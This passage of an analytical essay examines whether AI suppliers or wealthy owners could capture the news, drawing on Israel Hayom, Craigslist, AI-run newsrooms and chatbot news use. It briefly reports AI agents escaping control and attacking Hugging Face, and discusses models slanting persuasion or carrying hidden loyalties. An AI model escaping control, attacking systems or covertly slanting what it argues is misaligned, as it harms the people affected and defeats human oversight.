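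Their main existing example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles went into the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now fall into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. Sydney shows that a pattern can spread partly through machines, which is far less than machines determining what the public believes about politics.

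They imagine people relying on AI to select, interpret and often write the news. They compare human culture in this future with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider distribution for their art but remain marginal within modern states. Human journalism might likewise flourish in a niche. They say this is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would be less able to steer the culture around them. Avoiding AI would also be difficult, because once enough public discussion passes through it, anyone who opts out misses that discussion, much as someone who refuses a lawyer is at a disadvantage in court.

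Money would reinforce the trend, because companies that profit from replacing people with AI have a reason to push governments and the public to accept the change, and success gives them more money to do so. At the extreme, no human actor decides what people hear, so this isn't quite epistemic capture. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still wrote and checked most of the news, much of the old protection would remain.

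### Power for the companies that supply the AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than trained debaters and professional canvassers, and discusses the consequences. The obvious danger is that the richest campaigns, corporations and governments will get the best systems. Equal access would solve that problem, but it would leave suppliers with a different kind of power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.

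Suppose two campaigns are fighting over a law that would make AI companies liable for harm their products cause. Both pay the same price for the same model, and each reaches half the public. The model writes full, confident messages against the law, which move their listeners by 6 points on average, but it writes messages for the law with repeated caveats, and these move listeners by only 4. The net effect across the public is 1 point against the law (half of 6 minus half of 4). The figures are invented, but in this example the difference in persuasiveness comes entirely from the supplier.

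The supplier may not have planned this. Its lawyers might have asked for caution about legal liability, or its trainers might have found one side's arguments more sensible. Publishing the model's rules, as Forethought recommends, would help outsiders notice a ban on arguing for the law. They would have more trouble noticing that the model wrote a slightly weaker case for one side, and would have to test it on both sides to find out.

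The argument is weaker if campaigns can choose between suppliers. The experiments used models from four companies, and a campaign that got an unconvincing case from one model could try another. Suppliers would gain the most influence where they all had the same interest, for example over a law that makes AI companies liable. A company's power to refuse to let its model argue for a position also differs from the power to persuade, because the public can still hear about that position from others.

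Hackenburg and colleagues present this as a possible implication and didn't test whether any supplier had tilted a debate. They also describe the opposite possibility, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. They found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and they conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences. That gives suppliers more responsibility and also more influence.

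### Ownership, funding and distribution together

The campaign group MediaJustice makes a similar argument about the whole news business. In a March 2026 report, it claims that technology billionaires' ownership of outlets, funding of newsrooms and control of platforms "work as a single system".

The MediaJustice report's main example is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle. He financed the $8 billion merger that gave his son David's company control of Paramount and CBS News. According to the report, Oracle also controls the TikTok algorithm that serves 170 million Americans, and Ellison is building large data centers for AI. When the report came out, the family also stood to gain CNN through the purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. If it did, the same family would have a stake in producing the news, distributing it, and running the computers behind AI.

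Funding can influence outlets that the billionaires don't own. MediaJustice says that when California tried to replace Google's voluntary support for newsrooms with a tax, Google killed the legislation. A newsroom that annoyed Google could still count on money from the tax, but it could lose a grant. AI licensing deals can create a similar dependence. Even the New York Times, which sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, later licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training.

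These pressures could reinforce each other. An outlet that loses readers to a platform has less money, so it is more likely to accept the platform's grants or sell itself to a billionaire. MediaJustice says the recent purchases were possible because the buyers had enormous cash reserves and traditional media companies were deep in debt.

The deals it lists are mostly public, but the motive it gives for them, a wish to control "what counts as news", is inferred. The claim of a single system is plausible for the Ellisons, who hold several of the pieces themselves. It is less so for Google, Meta and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, because they have separate businesses and often compete. On most political questions they might look more like the quarrelling media barons of 1990s Russia than like the Kremlin that replaced them. They are most likely to seek the same outcome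 on matters that affect them all, such as AI regulation.

### What this view predicts

If somebody were following the Omega plan, we'd expect years of honest reporting and then a coordinated turn toward a political program. Without a plan, slant should appear early and follow financial interests. It should be strongest on subjects like copyright, AI regulation and the taxation of technology companies. There might be little slant on abortion or foreign policy, unless an owner or customers cared about those too.

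The two views also differ on whether the public would come to agree. An actor trying to capture the news wants people to end up believing roughly the same thing, even if it starts with a separate channel for each faction. Assistants that learn from their users' approval would instead give conservatives and progressives different answers, and the two groups would drift further apart.

Competition is a much bigger obstacle to a secret plan than to unplanned concentration, because a secret plan fails if a rival catches up. Rival companies face the same incentives, so their assistants could develop the same faults without any coordination. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make the problem worse, because companies that insist on human oversight may lose business to those that don't.

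Exposure would also have less effect. A single leaked document could ruin the Omegas, but a company that trains its assistant on customer ratings may have nothing comparable to leak. Auditors could check every major model for hidden loyalties, correctly find none, and still miss the concentration of control.

A gradual decline with many causes is hard to disprove, since almost any bad news about the media seems to fit it, but some parts of it are easier to test. Researchers could ask assistants the same political question while posing as users with different views, and check whether the answers change to suit each user. They could also compare how newsrooms cover AI companies before and after signing deals with them, using similar newsrooms without deals as a control group. If the assistants gave everyone the same answer and the coverage stayed just as critical, the case for capture without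 a plan would be much weaker.

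## The case that capture of the news is unlikely

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) called commentators' fears that generative AI would bring a "tech-enabled Armageddon" of false content overblown. Simon and Altay still held this view after the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they cite a study of 2 million WhatsApp messages from India, where fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 viral messages contained AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-enabled fakes or disinformation during the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Simon and Altay conclude that AI had no strong, measurable effect on those elections, though they don't exclude subtler effects.

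That record counts against the forecast that cheap fakes would overwhelm voters. It is much weaker evidence about capture, because no AI company is known to have tried to steer those elections through its own products. But the sceptics' reasons for doubting the forecast apply more widely, and several of them suggest that any actor trying to capture the news could fail at a necessary step.

### Demand limits what people read

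Producing more of something doesn't make people consume more of it unless they wanted more and couldn't get it. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that the average internet user sees very little misinformation, even though it is already plentiful and usually free, while good newspapers often charge. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and they go looking for it, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

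AI can also improve reliable reporting, which makes up far more of what people read. Simon, Altay and Mercier calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before misleading content's share of what people read grew. By similar reasoning, the free Omega channels wouldn't create demand for careful local reporting.

The Omegas, though, offer accurate reporting, and some people who want it may not be getting it, especially in towns that have lost their newspaper. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where little other information is available. Researchers could test this by opening free, well-staffed newsrooms in some towns but not in others and counting readers.

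The sceptics also observe that most people get their news from the same few mainstream outlets. This protects the public from new outlets, but it makes the established ones more valuable to a buyer, who doesn't have to create demand. The 20-to-100 calculation is not reassuring if the slant appears in sources that people already trust.

### Attention is scarce

When text costs less to produce, people don't get more time to read it. In the research that Simon and Altay review, a vocal minority follows politics closely, while the average user takes in little civic information and rarely shares any. Political messages compete with entertainment and with each other. Advertisers spent $1.35 billion on campaign ads on Google and Meta during the 2024 US presidential election, so one more message adds little to what is already there.

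AI reduces the cost of writing a message, but not the cost of getting it in front of people. If a campaign spent $1,000 on writing and $99,000 on advertising space, free AI writing would let it buy about 1 percent more space.

A chatbot avoids this cost because its users come to it. Someone who asks for help with a tax form in March may ask about a candidate in October. When Simon and Altay wrote, only about 7 percent of people in an international survey used AI for news, but use has grown since. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that millions of people now use chatbots to find or create information about elections, though that could still be a small share of voters.

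Scarce attention can also help a captor. A person who spends ten minutes a week on politics is hard to reach, but if one source reaches them, they probably won't see anything that corrects it. Researchers could estimate how common this is by asking volunteers to share their browsing and chatbot histories, then counting how many got nearly all their political information from one source.

### Readers consider who is talking

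The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than we tend to think. On his account, which Simon and Altay adopt, people practise "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and consider whether the source is reliable and means well. People accepted the news of Queen Elizabeth's death at once, and they believe physicists about things they can't check, because journalists and scientists have earned trust on such matters and agree with each other. But they trust a source less if it doesn't share their interests, which fits Stiglitz's point about readers who know who owns a paper.

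A good deal of evidence supports the sceptics. Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, in which people were good at spotting false news and tended to err by doubting true news. Repeating a claim usually makes people more likely to believe it, but the effect disappears if they don't trust the source. In one study, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump increased belief in them among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats.

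Simon and Altay also answer Barnes, who compared an AI companion's influence to a spouse's. Couples tend to share political views, but mainly because people choose partners who already agree with them. There is little evidence that one partner persuades the other. Simon and Altay see no strong reason to expect a chatbot to be much more persuasive than a spouse is over years of conversation.

Campaigns have a poor record too. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The campaign had only a small effect on turnout.

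These findings come from ordinary campaigns, where persuasion is unusually difficult. Voters already knew the parties, could recognise an advertisement, and heard from the other side throughout. A trusted news outlet could spend years on a subject where most people have no settled view and no party tells them what to think, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm. It would also choose which facts its audience heard first. Experiments with AI conversation have found larger shifts in opinion, though some of the effect may fade. So while the campaign studies are strong evidence about one more month of advertising before a presidential election, they are much weaker evidence about years of slanted news.

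The Omegas get past this vigilance by hiding their ownership and by repeatedly being right, which is how Mercier thinks sources earn trust. Simon and Altay themselves expect people to trust AI systems more as the systems become more accurate, but they think an AI's persuasiveness will still depend on whether sources people find reliable seem to agree with it.

*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* gives the sceptics partial support. It reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Warning people beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. A correction afterwards did reduce that influence, but only the warning and the correction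 together eliminated it.

But the warning was about AI in general, while Mercier's claim is about sources with something to gain. Researchers could test that claim directly by giving all participants the same slanted article about AI liability and telling half of them that an AI company owns the outlet.

### Rivals can answer in kind

Competitors usually have a reason to correct misleading news, which protects readers if corrections work. Simon and Altay think that using AI to mislead and being exposed by a competitor would be "a death sentence for most news sources". Competition between AI systems could strengthen this protection. If one company's chatbot left out the best arguments for a new law, another company's chatbot could supply them, and the law's supporters could use AI to write their replies. Tegmark's story leaves out this competition by giving the Omegas years without an equal.

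No company is known to have had such a lead in 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 data, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155, with overlapping margins of error. The best open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, was Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, at about 152. Since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025.

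Other estimates of the gap are mostly larger. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone. The newest figures come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The choice of test explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that tests with public questions understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on tests with secret questions.

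The gap may also be growing. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models, many of them open, could fall as much as nine months behind. It attributed this to tighter US rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and to American developers making it harder to train new models on the outputs of theirs. On the index it cited, Anthropic's leading model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between, so the leader would still have several strong competitors even if open models fell further behind.

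The Omegas spent two years building trust. A company with a lead of four months, or even nine, would face an equally capable rival long before it had done the same. But if AI began to speed up AI research, a lead of months could become a much larger gap in ability, as Forethought's report on coups warns. These measurements also cover only released models, so a chief executive who kept the best system for private use, as the one in Kastner's scenario does, might be further ahead than outsiders could tell.

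A company with a lead of several years could write better arguments than its critics and hide its slant from any AI they used to look for it. How much this would help is uncertain. Simon and Altay cite research suggesting that larger models may not write much more persuasive political messages than smaller ones, but that research covered single written messages, not long conversations.

Even if every company had equally good AI, some would have larger audiences than others. A person who consults only one assistant won't see where another contradicts it, just as most Russians never read *Novaya Gazeta*.

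Competition also gives little protection when all the large developers share an interest, as they might over AI liability. Open models would be especially useful in that case, even if they were a few months behind, because a developer can't easily stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. Researchers can already test for a shared bias by asking every major model to argue for and against the same law, then having readers judge both arguments without knowing which company's model wrote them.

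### Outlets depend on platforms and laws

Even an outlet with willing readers may depend on other companies' search engines, social networks and phone apps to reach many of them. Those companies can lower the outlet's ranking or remove its app, and a legislature can limit who may own it. In January 2025, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores for several weeks when a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app took effect.

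Simon and Altay know of no hostile actor that has taken control of a recommendation system like Meta's, and they think AI companies are unlikely to let outsiders send targeted political messages through chatbots. They say it "cannot be ruled out" that a company would manipulate its own system to please politicians or serve its own political aims. But they expect the law to make this somewhat harder, and people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, which would lead to a public backlash and intervention by regulators.

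I think this is the weakest of the sceptics' arguments against the capture stories, because it works best when the manipulator doesn't own the platform. Google develops AI and also runs the largest search engine and the Android app store, so it already controls much of how users reach its chatbot. Kastner's CEO controls social media rankings through his AI. The exception for subtle attempts is also large, since the captors in these stories intend their slant to be subtle.

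Laws can help someone take over the news as well as prevent it. According to MediaJustice, for instance, control of TikTok's American algorithm went to Oracle after the law on TikTok's ownership. Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media. In a country with weaker courts and fewer independent outlets, a company that pleased the government might meet very little resistance.

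Researchers could test in advance whether people would notice a subtle slant. A cooperating company could slant a test version of its chatbot by known amounts, and auditors and journalists could try to detect it. The smallest slant they caught would give a rough idea of how far a company could go without being noticed. It is much harder to test whether a government would act, especially if the slant helped it stay in office.

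## Can free, better-funded news win audiences from existing outlets?

A free news service can make a paid newspaper unprofitable even if most of the paper's subscribers stay. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month. It takes in $12 million a year and spends $9 million on reporters, editors, offices and software, leaving a profit of $3 million. Then a rival with a rich owner starts giving away similar news, and 30 percent of the subscribers cancel. The newspaper's income falls to $8.4 million, but its costs stay at $9 million, so it now loses $600,000 a year.

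The existing outlet would have stopped making money once it had lost a quarter of its subscribers. Its owners can raise the price to $10.72 a month and hope nobody else cancels, or they can lay off staff to save $600,000, which makes the free alternative even more attractive. The rival loses its whole budget every year but can continue for as long as its owner is willing to pay.

All this assumes that readers treat the free service as a replacement for a paid one. Sometimes they do, but a lot of free news seems to have done little harm to paid news.

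### Few people have a subscription to cancel

The Digital News Report (Reuters Institute, 2026), which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 17 percent of people in 20 richer countries pay for any online news, down from 18 percent a year earlier. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the share is 10 percent in the United Kingdom and 16 percent in the United States, where it fell by four points in a year. Most markets seem to have a ceiling of between 10 and 20 percent, but the share is 40 percent in Norway and 32 percent in Sweden.

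About five people in six already pay nothing for news, so another free service wouldn't save them money. Even a much better one may not attract people who don't want news. The share who say they are very or extremely interested in news fell from 59 percent to just under 46 percent in five years, and 42 percent now sometimes or often avoid it.

Existing outlets have been losing audiences, but no single rival has gained them. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of people who use news sites and apps fell from 63 to 51 percent, and the share who watch television news fell from 64 to 52 percent. News use of social and video platforms also fell, from 56 to 54 percent. Many people apparently dropped a news source without adding another.

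### A free newspaper with a billionaire behind it

*Israel Hayom* ("Israel Today") is the closest real counterpart to Tegmark's free channels. Sheldon Adelson, a casino magnate and one of the Republican Party's largest donors, launched the daily in July 2007. *Media Ownership as Political Investment* (Grossman, Margalit and Mitts, 2020) says he did so at the behest of Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition. Adelson denied starting it for Netanyahu's benefit. He said he wanted to give Israelis "a fair and balanced view of the news" (The Forward, *Adelson’s Israeli Newspaper at Center of Political Battle*).

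The paper began with 250,000 copies, which workers handed out in shopping malls, at large road junctions and at bus and train stations. It was a full newspaper in the same format as its paid competitors. It later lost about $27 million a year, although its editor, Amos Regev, had said that advertising would eventually make it profitable.

*Israel Hayom* gained readers quickly. Before the launch, *Yediot Ahronot* had about 40 percent of the newspaper market and *Maariv* had 17 percent. By the end of 2008, *Israel Hayom* was reaching 20 percent of the public and had passed *Maariv*. It drew level with *Yediot* in late 2010, and by 2015 it was reaching 40 percent.

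People across the political spectrum read it. In a 2016 survey of 2,438 people, 77 percent of right-wing respondents read it at least once a week, as did 70 percent of centrists and 55 percent of those on the left. Grossman and colleagues argue that a low price can lead readers to accept some slant they dislike. An owner who doesn't need a profit can therefore slant coverage further than a commercial publisher could before persuadable readers leave, though they will still leave if the slant goes too far.

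*Israel Hayom*'s slant was strongest on its front pages, which even a hurried reader would see. Grossman and colleagues compared the wording of *Israel Hayom* and *Yediot* with the platforms of right-wing and left-wing parties. By 2015, *Israel Hayom*'s front pages contained over 27 percent more right-wing language than *Yediot*'s, while the rest of the news pages differed much less. *Israel Hayom*'s front pages also gave more space to Iran and terrorism, and less to the economy, than *Yediot*'s did.

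On this measure, the two papers' front pages were similar at first and moved apart from 2010, just as *Israel Hayom* was catching up with its main competitor. That looks like the Omega plan of building an audience first and adding the slant later. But the headlines leaned right much earlier. Grossman and colleagues had coders read the main headlines from the six months before the 2009 election, and the coders judged 41 percent of *Israel Hayom*'s to be right-leaning, against 22 percent of *Yediot*'s. Critics had complained about *Israel Hayom*'s politics since its first months, but it still became the most widely read paper in the country.

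### What happened to its competitors

Slater and Pippert report in San Diego Jewish World that *Maariv*'s share of readers later fell to 3.5 percent. They quote Dan Caspi, a communications professor who blamed *Israel Hayom* for *Maariv*'s death and said that no other publisher could compete with Adelson's "deep pockets". *Maariv* did survive as a title, under new owners. The liberal daily *Haaretz*'s share fell only slightly, from 6.5 percent in 2006 to 6.1 percent. If these figures are comparable, *Israel Hayom* did the most damage to the weaker of two mainstream papers and very little to *Haaretz*, whose readers wanted something the free paper didn't offer.

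Regev's defence in The Forward was that printed papers had to be free to compete with free news websites. He had a point, since newspapers were losing print readers in many countries without a backer like Adelson, and nobody can say how *Maariv* would have done without *Israel Hayom*.

Some members of parliament tried to stop the paper by law. Their bill would have required any newspaper above a certain circulation to charge at least 75 percent of the price of the cheapest of the four biggest papers. It passed an initial vote in 2014. Netanyahu, by then prime minister, spoke to Adelson three times that evening. In December he called an election two years early, which Grossman and colleagues interpret as a way to block the bill. After winning, he made his coalition partners promise to support whatever media legislation the communications minister proposed. He then took that post himself and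 killed the bill.

Before the same election, Netanyahu had discussed a deal with *Yediot*'s owner, Arnon Mozes, and police later found recordings of their meetings. Netanyahu would discourage *Israel Hayom* from publishing a special weekend edition, and in return Mozes promised favourable coverage. Weekend editions bring in an estimated 50 to 70 percent of Israeli papers' revenue. The recordings became part of a criminal case against Netanyahu, who denies wrongdoing. Whatever the courts decide, the recordings suggest a danger that the Omega story leaves out. A politician with influence over a subsidised paper can offer to restrain it, and a competing publisher who is losing money has a reason to give favourable coverage in return.

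### How many votes it moved

To find out whether *Israel Hayom* changed votes, Grossman and colleagues bought readership surveys covering 25 media markets of roughly 150,000 adults each and matched them to election results in 931 localities. They then checked whether right-wing parties had gained more since the elections before 2007 in places where more people read the newspaper.

A simple comparison could mislead, because places already moving to the right might have been keener on a right-wing paper. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects how many people read the paper but shouldn't affect their votes in any other way. They chose *Yediot*'s readership in early 2007, just before *Israel Hayom* launched. People who regularly read a mainstream daily were likely to pick up a free one whatever their politics, so *Yediot*'s earlier readership predicted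 where the new paper would do well.

By this method, each extra percentage point of readership added about 0.26 points to the right's share of the vote in 2013 and 0.33 points in 2015. At the 2013 rate, ten more points of readership would add roughly 2.6 points, or about three of the 120 seats in parliament. The Journal of Politics published a revised version of the study in 2022. The researchers' summary on the JOP Blog, *Media Ownership as a Political Investment*, puts the right's share of the vote 2.1 points higher in a locality at the 75th percentile of readership than in one at the 25th. They found no effect on turnout, so the newspaper seems to have changed voters' minds, probably about security and Netanyahu's qualities as a leader.

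The direction of the effect in 2013 and 2015 is fairly convincing, but its size is much less certain. Another method in the 2020 draft, which followed the same localities across all the elections, gave only 0.10 to 0.14 points of right-wing vote per point of readership, less than half as much. For 2009, the simple comparison gave a negative effect, while the instrumental variable gave a positive one of 0.6 to 0.7. Grossman and colleagues attribute this to the paper's early distribution, which concentrated on the more liberal center of the country. The 931 localities also fall into only 25 markets, and every town in a market is assigned the same readership figure.

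Persuasion rates offer a check on the estimates. If 35 percent of people would have voted for the right anyway, an effect of 0.26 means that the paper persuaded 40 percent of the readers who weren't already convinced (0.26 divided by 0.65). The lower estimates give 15 to 21 percent. Forty percent would be very surprising for a newspaper whose politics were common knowledge, even over several years. The rate may be this high partly because the readership figures leave out occasional readers. In those figures, the paper reached 40 percent of people in 2015, but the survey a year later found that most people on the left, right and center read it at least weekly. Counting the occasional readers would spread the same change in votes over more people and lower the rate.

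On the other hand, comparing places with each other can't detect a shift that happened everywhere at once. If *Israel Hayom* changed what the whole country talked about, the estimates don't include that effect, so Grossman and colleagues regard them as a lower bound.

Good Authority's *Rich people who own newspapers can shift elections. Israel shows how* (2022) asks whether a paper like *Israel Hayom* could move votes in an American swing state. One reason to doubt it is that *Israel Hayom* launched a month after the first iPhone went on sale, when someone waiting for a train had little else to read. A new free news service now has to compete with everything on that person's phone.

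### Taking the income instead of the readers

American local newspapers used to earn much of their money from classified ads for jobs, flats and used cars. Craigslist, a website where people could post most such ads for free, started in San Francisco in 1995 and spread to other cities. It published no news, so any harm it did to newspapers came from taking their advertising.

Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2024), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's gradual spread to measure the damage to newspapers between 1995 and 2009. They looked at newspapers before and after Craigslist reached their area, and compared those that had relied heavily on classified ads with those that hadn't. The wider internet affected both groups, so the difference between them should mostly reflect Craigslist's effect.

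The papers that depended on classifieds cut newsroom staff, and editors who covered politics were especially likely to lose their jobs. Political coverage shrank, and readership then declined, particularly among people with a strong interest in politics. Voting also became more partisan in the affected areas, and more extreme candidates ran for Congress and did better.

An earlier study, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* by Seamans and Zhu (2014), estimates the size of the effect. Newspapers that were more exposed to Craigslist cut their classified rates by about 21 percent relative to other newspapers, raised subscription prices by about 3 percent, and lost about 4 percent of their circulation. As the invented newspaper's owners might, they charged their remaining readers more for a product that was getting worse.

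An AI company could weaken the press as Craigslist did. But Craigslist displaced newspapers without giving its owners any say over what the papers' former readers believed, as was also the case in *EPIC 2014*.

### Free news that left paid news standing

Free, well-funded news doesn't necessarily drive out paid news. *Crowding out* (Sehl, Fletcher and Picard, 2020) examined the 28 countries that then made up the European Union and found little or no sign that private media were weaker where public broadcasters were strong. Norway, which isn't a member, has a large public broadcaster with a free news site and also the highest share of people paying for online news.

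That's reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than the Craigslist study. Norway is rich and subsidises its newspapers, and comparisons between countries can't rule out that even more Norwegians would pay for news if the public broadcaster closed its website. Public broadcasters also follow rules that wouldn't bind a hostile billionaire. For example, German law limits how far public broadcasters' websites may resemble a newspaper. Private outlets have also had decades to adapt to public broadcasters, whereas *Maariv* had about a year before *Israel Hayom* overtook it.

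Free commuter papers are a closer comparison. *Metro* began in Stockholm in 1995, and similar papers soon spread across Europe. In 2016 they still had an estimated 2.57 million readers in France and 2.3 million in the United Kingdom, according to figures cited by Grossman and colleagues. *The Simultaneous Rise and Fall of Free and Paid Newspapers in Europe* (Piet Bakker, 2008) concluded that free papers couldn't be solely to blame for the decline of paid ones. Most commuter papers ran short items to read on a short journey, so they were a poor substitute for a full newspaper. They also depended on advertising, and many closed when they could no longer sell enough of it. Adelson's paper was a much closer substitute and didn't have to make money.

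Online personalities who post about the news also mostly supplement people's other news sources. In the Digital News Report, 27 percent of people had come across news from these personalities in the past week, but only 3 percent said such personalities met all their news needs.

### Newsrooms run by AI

AI has made it possible to run a small news site for very little money. The Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya lists about thirty such projects in her database of how news organisations use AI. Gretel Kahn interviewed people behind five of them, in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, for the Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026).

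The best known is RuntimeWire, which the entrepreneur Ryan Merket launched in Austin, Texas, in May 2026. That summer, OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, about how more than a thousand of the company's AI agents had got out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Merket wasn't there, but he told Gizmodo (*An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*) that he noticed a photograph on X containing a QR code for the talk's live captions. He gave the transcript to his AI system, which researched, wrote and checked an article that he then approved. The first version came out in about six minutes, roughly three hours before *Wired*'s article.

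It was a real scoop, but unusually easy for an AI to get, because OpenAI's staff had chosen to tell the story in public and the captions turned it into text. The AI didn't have to find a source, win their trust or notice that somebody was lying. Gizmodo found the article flat and mechanical, with none of the depth of an investigation.

Redazione Zero, in Italy, goes further and publishes without any human review. According to Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), two AI agents, one using an Anthropic model and the other an OpenAI model, gather the news separately each morning. They choose and write stories under a published charter, and other AI systems check the drafts and can block them. The charter bans crime and court stories and medical advice, and normally requires two independent sources. Readers can object to a story and should get an answer within 48 hours. The publisher,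 a software developer, decides on corrections himself instead of leaving them to the AI.

Moj Kraj ("My Area"), in Croatia, is the most relevant example for places that have lost their newspaper. It covers more than 124 towns by monitoring over 2,000 sources, such as council websites and notices from utility companies. According to the Russian outlet 72news.ru, its software writes about a hundred drafts a day, and the 20 to 30 that pass its automatic checks appear on the site. Few publishers could pay people to check 2,000 sources every day. A resident who wants to know when the water will be off may have no other source, so Moj Kraj could win an audience without taking it from existing outlets.

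In Montreal, an entrepreneur has revived *Journal Métro*, a free commuter paper that went bankrupt. He employs one editor, who works on the harder local stories while AI drafts the routine ones.

Audience figures for these sites are scarce. RuntimeWire says that people read its articles over 118,000 times in one month, which is less than half the number of copies in *Israel Hayom*'s first print run. Salkever's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans* puts RuntimeWire's running costs at roughly $100 a day. At that price, the money *Israel Hayom* lost in a year would fund about 740 such sites for a year. But much of Adelson's money went on printing and distributing a full newspaper, which AI doesn't make much cheaper.

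## Can chatbots and AI search displace outlets without buying them?

When somebody asks Google or a chatbot whether the city council approved a new stadium, the software finds relevant pages, often including a local newspaper's report, and writes an answer from them. The reader gets the result without opening the newspaper's page. The newspaper paid a reporter to cover the meeting, but it earns no advertising money from this reader and has no chance to sell them a subscription. Unlike Craigslist, which took the advertising that paid for reporting, AI search uses newspapers' own reporting to take visits away from them.

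Google added AI summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results in 2024. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the system writes each summary from web pages, not only from what the model learned in training, and that Google says the cited links come from its top results. Publishers may have little choice about taking part. McClatchy owns the Miami Herald and many other American local papers. Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* reports that Tony Hunter, who runs McClatchy, told his staff that Google had forced the company to "participate in the AI Summaries or they will take us off of search". McClatchy is suing Google, so this is one side's account.

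### Who gets news from chatbots

The share of people who use a chatbot for news each week rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but only 1 percent call chatbots their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use is highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 17 percent, and falls to 5 percent in the oldest group. These are the broadest figures on chatbot use for news, and they come from the Digital News Report survey, which YouGov ran online in January and February 2026 with quotas meant to make respondents representative of each country.

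Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. In South Korea the share reached 14 percent. The share stayed at 4 percent in the United Kingdom and 6 percent in the United States, Tobitt reports. Low trust in news from chatbots may be one reason it didn't grow there.

So far, chatbots seem to add to people's news more than they replace it. The heaviest news consumers are the most likely to use them (18 percent, compared with 7 percent of people who check the news once a day), and the most common use is to ask a follow-up question about a story. But a third of users ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which gives chatbots some influence over the reputation of outlets they compete with for readers.

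Across 27 markets, 4 percent of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines and 17 percent for social media. This comparison exaggerates the problem because only 9 percent of people in those markets use chatbots for news. Among those who do, 42 percent say they always or often click through. These figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people click.

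Social and video platforms began drawing audiences away from news outlets before chatbots did. In 2026 they overtook both television and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way to get news, and the share of people who get news only from these platforms has risen from 6 to 12 percent. But much of what people see there still comes from established outlets, so audiences can move to a platform while outlets continue to do the reporting.

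### What AI summaries do to clicks

The survey's chatbot figures leave out AI search summaries, which people see without choosing to. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on 900 American adults who had installed software that recorded which pages they visited. In March 2025, 58 percent of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Summaries appeared for 18 percent of the 68,879 searches Pew examined.

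People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

Pages with and without summaries came from different kinds of search, so the summaries may account for only part of the nearly 50 percent gap in clicks. Google produced a summary for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types "Miami Herald" wants to open a website, while somebody who asks when the clocks go back wants a date and might have found it without clicking even before AI. Pew also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, so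 some participants may have seen something different in March.

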